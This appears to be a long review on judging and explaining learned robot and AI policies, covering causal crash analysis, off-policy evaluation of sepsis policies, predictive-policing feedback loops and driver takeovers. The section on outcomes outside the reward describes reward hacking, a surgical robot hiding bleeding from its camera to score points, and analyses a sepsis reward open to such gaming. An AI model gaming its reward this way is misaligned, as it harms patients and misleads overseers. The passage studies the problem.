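| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

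For small scenes, the ranking adds more computation than it saves. With 15 obstacles, the guided search with the last step needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search, and it always found an equally small explanation. Without the last step it was faster, but its explanations had a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), a press article about this work, describes savings of "orders of magnitude". The largest saving in the results is about tenfold, achieved only by skipping the last step, which makes the explanations about three times as large as necessary.

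Finding necessary explanations also takes many simulator runs. Yaacov and colleagues tested scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles in two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. The guided search needed between about 5% and 78% fewer runs than the exhaustive search, depending on the setting. On one narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the guided search still took 2,305 runs on average.

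They then tested whether necessary explanations help to repair a failing scene. Their program was limited to 400 runs. It used a third of them to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations until the car passed. It succeeded in every LiteRacer setting. In MetaDrive it sometimes failed, but had the highest success rate of the three methods tested. Moving obstacles at random also succeeded every time in LiteRacer, but the program found smaller changes. On one track with 19 obstacles, its repaired scenes were at a distance of 0.42 from the original, against 1.03 for random search. The 400 runs usually took 7 to 20 minutes on a server.

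Deleting an obstacle is a crude intervention, since a small move may be enough to prevent a crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves obstacles and assigns more responsibility to those that need only a small move to prevent the crash. In one scene, deleting any of five obstacles prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave the highest scores to the three that formed the sufficient explanation. In tests with 10 to 14 obstacles, it consistently reduced the number of runs needed.

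This scene also shows why engineers can't work out one kind of explanation from the other. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, yet deleting only obstacle 0 from the full track prevented it. Some other obstacle must then have changed the car's path. Because obstacles interact in this way, engineers have to run the simulation to learn what removing one will do.

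### Searching for failures in advance

The 32 crashes came from falsification, in which a program searches for scenes where the car breaks its specification. Falsification gives engineers failures to study before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't show how often such failures would happen on the road, because the program looks for the worst cases.

RoboMD searches for conditions in which a robot arm is likely to fail. Engineers first record the arm's successes and failures while varying conditions such as lighting, table colour and objects. They use these recordings to train a network that places scenes with similar outcomes close together on a map. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then moves through this map and earns rewards for reaching regions where failure is likely. It takes the outcome of each imagined scene from the nearest recorded one, so the search itself needs no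 new robot trials.

Sagar and colleagues report that RoboMD found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models. On 21 variations unseen in training, its accuracy in simulation was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task and policy. Its findings are therefore useful for choosing what to test next, but engineers still have to confirm them on the robot. They can also be useful for retraining. One lifting policy improved from 67.9% to 92.8% after training on the failures RoboMD ranked highest. Training on all the known failures raised it to only 85.5% and required about seven times as much data.

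### What these methods take for granted

The causal method needs a simulator that behaves like the world. The LiteRacer and MetaDrive results don't show how hard this is, because the crashes and the explanations came from the same simulator. After a real incident, engineers should first rerun the scene unchanged. If the car slowed on the wet street but not in the simulation, the simulator lacks whatever mattered, perhaps a radar reflection from a metal sign, and deleting objects from the simulated scene won't reveal the cause. If the car does slow in the simulation, it may be for a different reason, so engineers should test the main finding physically where that is safe.

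Elimelech and colleagues also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. On a real street, sensor noise and other drivers' behavior vary, so engineers would have to repeat each run several times and compare how often the failure occurs. With 20 repetitions each, the 399 runs in the 15-obstacle case would become about 8,000.

The method also assumes that removing one object doesn't affect the others. This is true of obstacles on a track, but if engineers delete a parked van from a street, a pedestrian who was walking around it would have taken a different path without it. The problem is worse in surgery, because deleting a blood vessel from a simulated gallbladder always changes the tissue around it. None of the experiments with monitors or reruns involved a surgical or police robot.

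Finally, someone has to define failure in advance. This is easy for a car that hits an obstacle, but it was harder in Mahato and Ren's household tasks, where the program labeled a failed run as stalled if the arm moved less than 0.015 simulator units closer to its target over 25 steps. The researchers had not checked these labels by hand, and the program could have mislabeled a run in which the robot paused for a good reason before failing in some other way. For the car in the rain, engineers could search for the parts of the street that made it slow to 25 km/h, but they would still have to decide whether slowing there was a failure.

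## Judging whether an unexpected action is an error or a better strategy

An engineer who has found out why a car slowed to 25 km/h on an apparently empty street still has to decide whether it should have. Five checks can help, and it makes sense to do them in this order:

1. Check whether the action broke a binding constraint.
2. Compare its results with those of the expert's alternative, using a measure that played no part in training.
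3. Change the scene and see whether the reason for the action still holds.
4. Ask experts to compare the two actions without telling them which was the machine's.
5. Let the robot act this way in limited use, with someone ready to intervene.

The first four need only simulators, records and experts' time, so nobody gets hurt if the action turns out to be an error, but the fifth exposes people to the action.

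### Good results and good reasons

One good or bad result is weak evidence about an action. The reason for the action matters as well, which gives four combinations:

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | A car slows in the rain because its radar has detected a real stopped vehicle, and it stops in time. | A test car stops short of a cyclist, but only because emergency braking overrides a planner on a collision course. |
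| **Bad outcome** | A car slows for the same real vehicle, and a driver following too closely hits it from behind. | A test car keeps stopping at one spot because its planner represents a stopped vehicle that isn't there. |

Slowing for a real vehicle is a novel correct strategy if it works at least as well as what an expert driver would do. The rear-end collision doesn't make it an error, because errors are defined by comparing expected values rather than single outcomes. Engineers who retrained the policy to avoid that collision might teach it to ignore real vehicles. The planner in the cyclist case caused no accident, but it needs repair as urgently as the one that stopped for a phantom vehicle.

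A correct decision can look like a mistake most of the time. Suppose slowing carries a penalty of 1 unit for delay and collision risk, while driving on carries a penalty of 200 units if a stopped vehicle is ahead and none if the road is clear. Slowing is then better whenever the chance of a stopped vehicle exceeds 1 in 200. If a faint radar echo puts that chance at 5%, the car should slow, even though the road will turn out to be clear in 19 cases out of 20.

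### Confirmed novelty in Go and chess

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo's move 37 completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. AlphaGo won the game, but this doesn't prove the move was good, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. Go allows a much better test, in which a program plays on from the same position a thousand times, making the surprising move in half of the games and the expected move in the other half, and counts the wins for each.

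Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal values for patterns that accompany a plan lasting several moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another program that didn't know the underlying concept could learn it from examples and use it.

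Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and took a second test with new ones. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of 52 afterward.

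An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters had learned to think like AlphaZero. AlphaZero's superhuman results are the main evidence that its moves are good. They are weaker evidence for any single move, since Schut and colleagues cite research in which altered inputs misled AlphaZero. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, which could have affected the scores because there were so few puzzles. Still, the grandmasters' comments support the scores, because the players could often explain what a move achieved after seeing the calculation.

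Unexpected actions are easier to judge in chess because everyone agrees on who won, the rules are complete, and a position can be replayed. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to check there than in science or medicine. In other settings, there is often no agreed expert action to compare with. On a street, a slower car may be safer for pedestrians but delay the bus behind it, and the same situation can't be replayed. In intensive care, *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate the right balance of fluids and drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

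### Constraints and habits

The hard part of checking binding constraints is distinguishing them from habits. A chess player may not leave the king in check but may give up the queen for lesser pieces, even though players are usually taught not to. One of AlphaZero's lines includes such a sacrifice. A reviewer who treated "never give up the queen" as a constraint would have rejected that line without examining it.

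Doctors have traditionally treated sepsis by aiming for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg and giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight. But *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports growing doubt that a single pressure target suits every patient. A policy that departs from the target may be wrong, but the departure alone doesn't prove it. To identify errors, a reviewer needs a short list of things that must never happen. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four such hazards for the AI Clinician, a learned policy that recommends doses for sepsis patients.

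Reviewers should settle the list of rules before they look at the action, or they will be tempted to add a rule that prohibits it or drop one that it broke. They also have to rank rules that can conflict, because they can't determine by testing which one should take priority. For example, a car may have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through.

An action that passes this check still needs further review. Driving at 25 km/h is legal on most city streets, so a reviewer can't judge from legality alone whether the car should have slowed.

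### Outcomes outside the reward

A policy that exploits a flaw in its reward can look excellent until someone measures something other than that reward. For example, a surgical robot might earn a point for every second in which no blood appears in the camera image. It could earn full points by sealing the bleeding vessel or by pushing a fold of tissue in front of it. An observer who saw only the score might mistake the second method for a clever new technique, but measuring the patient's blood loss would quickly show that the vessel was still bleeding.

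A published reward for septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, may have a similar weakness. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to train OVISS, a policy that decides every hour whether to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients already receiving norepinephrine, which does the same. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. The small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. If later points counted as much as early ones, the policy would finish one point ahead on a patient whose norepinephrine dose fell in 21 separate hours before death.

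Nobody has shown that OVISS exploits this. Its creators also tried weighting every component of the reward equally, but that made death count for even less. Murray and colleagues suggest a more useful test, in which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death. If the policy's advantage disappears under this test, the advantage came from the small rewards.

An odd preference can also come from the list of actions the engineers provided. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a policy that could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing tube. It used the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and took the only action it had. When the researchers added fluids and drugs to the list, the excess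 disappeared.

For a self-driving car, engineers can simulate both the unexpected action and the expected one, then compare collisions, near misses and delay, as long as none of these was part of the training reward. Someone still has to decide how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid one near miss. Doctors can't try both treatments on the same patient from the same starting point, so researchers who develop medical policies usually use records of past patients.

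### The AI Clinician and the limits of doctors' records

The AI Clinician is advisory software rather than a robot, but it is the best-known attempt to show that a learned policy treats patients better than doctors do. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the system in 2018 and discussed it the next year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients, with each stay divided into four-hour blocks. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the program sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and test results. For each state, it picks whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses has the highest estimated value.

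In its 2018 announcement *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London claimed that the system's decision matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. No patient had received treatment on the system's advice. The claim rests on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform.

The standard method is importance sampling. Let β be the doctors' policy and π the new one. For N patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

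V(π) ≈ (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ, summed over all patients n

where Rₙ is the patient's outcome, scored as a reward, and the weight wₙ is

wₙ = the product, over every decision t, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Each fraction is the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors would have taken it. For example, in a case with only one decision, the new policy might always give a drug that doctors give to one patient in four. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.25 = 4, because that patient also represents three similar patients who weren't treated, and the untreated patients get a weight of 0. If there are 100 patients and 20 of the 25 treated ones survive, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is (20 × 4) / 100 = 80%.

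The method breaks down over a series of decisions. If doctors chose the policy's action one time in ten, independently at each of five steps, a record would match all the way through with a probability of

(1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000

That record would have a weight of 100,000. In a database of 100,000 patients, the estimate would then typically depend on whether one person lived or died.

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, measured this problem on sepsis records, using the same numbers of states and treatments as that system. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had records that matched the learned policy throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 records.

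One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs above all the others. The only records that matched this policy belonged to patients who had needed neither treatment, and most of them were less ill to begin with. Another approach builds a statistical model of patients from the records and tests the policy on it. This gave the learned policy a score of around 70, higher than the score of about 50 that saving every patient would have earned. The doctors' results scored about 30.

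Researchers sometimes defend a learned treatment policy by plotting death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and showing that the fewest deaths occur where the two agree. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small on the scale of the plot, so nearly any policy would have looked right.

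The learned policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There was no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm's estimates suggested that something doctors rarely did might work better. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) summarises a related 2019 critique that rare treatments can have high estimated values that are mostly noise.

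Chance alone can make an ineffective treatment look like a discovery. Suppose 40% of very ill patients survive whatever the treatment, and doctors have tried each of 20 rare treatments on three patients. The chance that all three survive on a given treatment is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is about 73%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest survival rate will then recommend one that does no good.

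Larger databases don't remove the difficulty. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose drugs for stroke patients and evaluated them on 44,894 cases. With importance sampling, Rhee could effectively use only 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients, and so relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the rewards a policy would earn. With a common type of reward, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0069 points. When the reward also penalised early worsening, the apparent advantage grew to 0.0101 and was statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

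The reward depended largely on how disabled patients were after three months, which reflects how ill they were on arrival as well as how well the treatment worked. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict disability from the condition on arrival and rewarded only the difference between the predicted and actual results. On the disability scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), the original reward favours a patient who reaches 2 over one who reaches 3, even if the first was expected to reach 1 and the second 4. The corrected reward favours the second patient, who did better than expected. When both parts of the reward were corrected this way, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.291).

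Before the correction, the result had passed a standard test for hidden differences between patients, with a very high score. That test measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to account for the result, but it couldn't detect a bias that came from the reward itself. The correction is not perfect either, and Rhee treats it as a stress test, not as proof that the treatment choices make no difference.

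Medical records contain no outcomes for actions doctors never took, so they cannot show whether a truly new action is better. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate only actions that doctors have taken often enough, and policies similar to existing practice. Off-policy evaluation can therefore help show which of several familiar treatments works best, but it could not have confirmed a medical equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

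### Changing the scene

A sound reason for an unexpected action should still hold when irrelevant details change, but not when the relevant one does. In one chess position, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, although the grandmaster had chosen a more natural square. The move provokes the pawn to advance, which weakens the black king's defences. In a critical line, White can then sacrifice the queen and get the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. Because the result depends on one pawn's position, an analyst can state the reason for the bishop move and test it in other positions.

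To test why the car slowed, engineers would remove the stopped vehicle but keep the rain, then put the vehicle back and change the shopfronts, road markings and time of day. If the car slows only when the stopped vehicle is there, it is probably slowing for a good reason. Engineers should also remove objects in combination, as they would when investigating a crash.

Besides varying the scene, researchers can retrain the policy and check whether it still chooses the unexpected action. Gottesman and colleagues divided sepsis patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this four times on the same data with a different random start for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement dropped to 14%. A recommendation that changes with the random start is unlikely to reflect anything about the patient. Agreement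 would be only weak evidence that a choice is right, though, because policies trained on the same records can share a bias.

This check can show that the policy responds to a stopped vehicle, but we still need the comparison of outcomes to judge whether slowing is worth the delay. The check also covers only the changes someone thought of making, and a reason that holds in 200 simulated streets may not hold in another town.

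### Experts who don't know which action was the machine's

People tend to judge an action more favorably or more harshly once they know a machine took it. A blind comparison avoids this by showing reviewers the same scene with the robot's action and with an expert's, in random order and without the outcome. Reviewers say which action they would choose and what could go wrong with the other. Several reviewers should judge each pair separately, because experts disagree. Rhee notes that prescriptions for the same type of stroke differ considerably among 20 Korean hospitals, so a policy that departs from practice in one hospital may match it in another.

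Blinding is sometimes difficult because the machine is easy to recognise, as when a car crawls along an empty street. Engineers can make the machine harder to recognise by including pairs in which the slow car had a human driver, or pairs in which both drivers were human.

Experts are good at noticing relevant factors that a policy leaves out, such as a drug interaction or a school around the corner. They judge new strategies less reliably, because those strategies break habits that experts share. A blind panel of Go experts might well have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. In the chess study, the grandmasters initially chose a different move from AlphaZero's in 39 of 52 puzzles. One of them also failed to learn a concept after studying it, but that doesn't mean the concept was wrong.

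A second round of review can help. After recording their blind judgements, the reviewers see the evidence for the machine's reason, such as the radar record or the line of play, and judge again. If they change their minds and can apply the reason correctly to new cases, as the grandmasters sometimes did, that is much better evidence for the action than approval alone. If they still object, their objections are worth testing in the simulator rather than settling by majority vote, which would discard most of what the reviewers know.

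### Limited use and the arithmetic of zero failures

Limited use can begin with the policy running on live data while people continue to make the decisions. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for such a test. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a further study in which the program would run in real time in working intensive-care units, with doctors as its only users. The study is planned to include 64 patients and test whether such use is feasible before a large randomised trial. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists four units in two British hospital trusts and says recruitment has not started, though trial registers are often out of date. No randomised result for the AI Clinician appears to have been published.

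OVISS is at a similar stage. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients in three outside databases, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of dying were 19% lower when treatment followed the policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients and calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the result. Murray and colleagues point out that a fairly weak factor would be enough, with an association of only 46% with treatment and 46% with death. The records omitted several possible factors, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found, at most, a slight effect on mortality (a relative risk of 0.95, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.04).

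A trial now under way at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho addresses part of the question, according to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial. The hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other blood-pressure drugs is fairly low and waiting until that dose is four times as high. The outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, OVISS's preference for early treatment was probably correct. The trial won't show whether OVISS's patient-by-patient recommendations are better than a simple threshold. As Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, OVISS did not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

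Small trials without a failure are easy to overrate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its test, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 31%. The surgical policy's true failure rate may be far lower, but eight successes are too few to show that. Thirty successes without a failure would lower the limit to 9.5%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Bench tests on pig organs don't meet the second assumption.

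For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Waymo's total of more than 200 million driverless miles would fall short even if none of them had involved a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to roughly 470 million miles. A fleet takes years to drive that far, and its engineers keep changing the policy in the meantime.

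Those totals are for judging a whole policy on its rarest failures. A single type of deviation can be easier to judge if it happens often and its effects show up quickly. Suppose cars in a fleet slow down unexpectedly in the rain once every 50,000 miles. In 200 million miles there would be 4,000 cases, enough to compare how often the following driver had to brake hard and how often there was a hazard ahead. If both actions looked equally safe in the earlier checks, engineers could also let the car choose its own speed in a random half of these cases and keep to the normal speed in the rest. On a street, this is the closest substitute for replaying the same situation with a different action, as one can with a Go position.

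### Why police records may not decide the matter

Suppose a patrol robot spends most nights in one district, although experienced officers would have divided the time equally between two. Its operator reports that the robot has detected more offences than the officers did. This doesn't settle whether the robot's choice is an error or a better strategy, because the number of detections depends partly on where the robot goes.

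Suppose a patrol would find one offence a night in either of two districts, and a robot always patrols the district with more recorded offences. District A starts with 11 recorded offences and district B with 10. The robot goes to A, finds an offence and adds it to A's record, so it returns to A the next night. After 30 nights, the records show 41 offences in A and 10 in B. A now looks four times as dangerous, although the two districts are identical. Dividing the new detections by the number of patrols wouldn't help, because the robot never patrolled B. Off-policy evaluation fails for the same reason when it has to assess a treatment that doctors never tried.

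Researchers have studied this problem in crime-prediction software, not in robots. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves with a mathematical model that such software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public weakens this loop but doesn't eliminate it. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a widely used prediction program, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. Arrests made there could then become training data for the next prediction.

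Part of the problem has a technical solution. Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the data before they reach the program can stop the loop in their model and let the program learn the true rates. A police force could also send the robot to randomly chosen streets on some nights, or survey residents about crimes they never reported. The operator could use these data to find out whether the robot's patrols detect more crime than the officers' would have.

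That would still not show whether the robot's strategy is better. It might detect ten more offences a month and lead to forty more stops of people who had done nothing wrong. Some residents would accept that and others would not, and those who are stopped most often may have the least influence over the decision. The expected value U, which defines an error, depends on how much weight each of these effects receives. Engineers can measure the effects, but they have no special authority to set the weights. Unless some accountable body has set them beforehand, the robot's choice of district can't be classed as either an error or an improvement, however good the data are. Whatever the weights, a person who is stopped may be owed a reason that doesn't depend on averages.

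## Explaining a policy to the people who supervise it

When an automated car slows itself to 25 km/h in the rain, the driver has a few seconds to decide whether to intervene. To decide well, a supervisor must predict what the robot will do next and recognise the situations it can't handle. Both depend on the supervisor's mental model, a working idea of what the robot will do and why. Engineers can improve that model by training people before they use the robot, displaying information while it works, or letting them question its behaviour afterwards. The kind of explanation people can use depends largely on how much time they have in each case.

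### Time and attention

Researchers know most about supervisors who drive cars with Level 2 assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking back control and analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off, so most of these takeovers probably began with the driver's own judgement that something was wrong.

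Danger often increases for a moment after the driver takes over. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second, it is 4 seconds. If the closing speed stays the same for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 14 metres and the time to collision to 2.8 seconds. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than it had in the five seconds before. In cases with braking, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover, on average. Some of this drop is unavoidable because brakes take time to work, and the finding doesn't show that the assistance system would have done better.

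The recordings also give a clue about what prompts drivers to take over. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after each takeover, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to switch off the system when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated person would have allowed. If drivers judge a car by how they would drive, they will also interrupt a policy that brakes later than they would but just as safely.

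*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, cites 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. At 90 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the shorter time and 78 in the longer. Averages also hide slow drivers. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Simulator times can also be misleading. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover displays, notes that its participants may have reacted faster than real drivers because some could roughly predict when they would have to take over.

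At 90 km/h, a driver who spends two seconds reading an explanation travels 50 metres without watching the road. Other supervisors have longer. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), the psychologist Ben Morrison points out that airline pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem. The operator of a patrol robot that can safely stop on an empty pavement may have as long as they like.

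Automation also makes people less attentive. In *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies for the UK Department for Transport and found that drivers tended to overestimate what Level 2 systems can do and were less aware of their surroundings than when driving manually. Drivers may not notice this. Downes describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator. With automation they rated their own awareness higher, yet the car travelled further before they reacted to a hazard. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle signalling a turn, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

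### Showing the situations that matter

Before people use a robot, there is time to show them how it behaves, but nobody can watch it in every possible situation. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing only the situations in which the choice of action matters most to the policy. They call a state s critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

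where Q(s, a) is again the total future reward expected after action a, the maximum and the average cover all available actions, and t is a threshold the engineers choose. If three actions have values of 10, 2 and 0, the average is 4 and the gap is 6. If the values are 10, 9 and 8, the average is 9 and the gap is only 1. With a threshold of 3, only the first state is critical.

The two cases might be a car that must brake for the vehicle in front and a car on an empty motorway. To produce a summary, the researchers ran a simulated driving policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical tenth of the states. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed people the policy's action in the most critical state from each group.

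A supervisor can learn from what a policy summary leaves out as well as from what it shows. Suppose a summary shows a car stopping at red lights, for a pedestrian on a crossing, and at an empty crossing. One person might refuse to ride in the car because stopping at an empty crossing is a mistake. Another might accept the car but get ready to brake for pedestrians away from crossings, since the summary doesn't show it stopping for them.

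Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to flawed summaries, using the game Pong and 72 online participants. Those who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it far less than those who saw a correct summary. Leaving out a critical state, or adding one that wasn't critical, did not significantly change the ratings. Even after a correct summary, almost half of the participants said they would take control in a situation like one they had just seen the policy handle.

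In the main study, 60 people compared two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640. The second policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw either critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute recording of each policy. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly. Participants answered questions about particular scenes and did not have to intervene in a moving car.

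The method selects scenes using the policy's own estimates of value. If a policy has never learned to avoid pedestrians, it may give every action a similar value when a pedestrian steps into the road, so the scene will not appear in the summary. The supervisor then has to notice the omission, and the Pong participants mostly did not hold such omissions against the policy. Engineers could reduce this risk by asking experts to list dangerous scenes and showing the policy's action in each, whether or not the policy treats the scene as critical.

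Comparing the best action with the average can also miss a state where only a few actions are disastrous. The researchers divided steering into 200 possible actions. If 199 of them are worth 10 points and one is worth −90, the average is 9.5. The best action is only 0.5 above that, so the state won't count as critical. VIPER's weight compares the best action with the worst, so it would be 100.

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has odd critical states. They suspect that such a policy doesn't understand the task and will fail in new situations. That is a sensible default assumption for a passenger, but an engineer should test the odd states first, since there may be a good reason they are critical.

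### Teaching with mistakes

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this with two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package while avoiding mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each later step. Participants didn't know the penalties and had to infer them from demonstrations. The display showed mud and other features as coloured shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about mud.

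After each lesson, the 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's path on a new grid. Another 13 did the same and explained their predictions in writing. The remaining 12 first saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the correct path. All three groups received feedback on wrong answers. Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes in an earlier study, such as driving through mud because its penalty seemed smaller than that of a two-step detour.

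One measure was whether the predicted path was optimal. The other was regret, the difference in total reward between the robot's path and the predicted one. Regret distinguishes small mistakes from serious ones. If driving through mud loses 3 points and a detour loses 2, someone who predicts that the taxi will drive through the mud has a regret of 1.

Participants took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 of the 39 returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The type of lesson had no significant effect on either test, on how much people felt they had learned, or on how tiring they found the task. Narayan nevertheless concludes in the thesis's abstract that wrong examples and written explanations improve retention. Average scores rose in both of those groups between the two tests and fell in the control group, but the differences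 were far from significant (p = 0.590 for optimal answers and 0.234 for regret). Only eight to twelve people per group took the second test, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and rewards of features on the grid. They generally predicted the robot's path better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. Reasoning about costs may help, or people who had already worked out the policy may have found it easier to describe its costs.

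A supervisor who also teaches the robot can infer from its questions what it has and hasn't learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble a chair. The arm shows two ways of carrying a chair leg, one towards the table and one away from it, and asks which the person prefers. The person can infer that the arm has learned how to pick up the leg but not where to put it.

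### Displays while the robot is working

A display can show people what the robot is doing now, but it competes with the task for their attention. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects in the video game Minecraft. A person had to build a house while a simulated robot gathered materials and crafted parts. The robot followed decision trees with four leaves each. People saw no explanation, a short phrase describing the robot's current decision, or the trees with the active branches highlighted.

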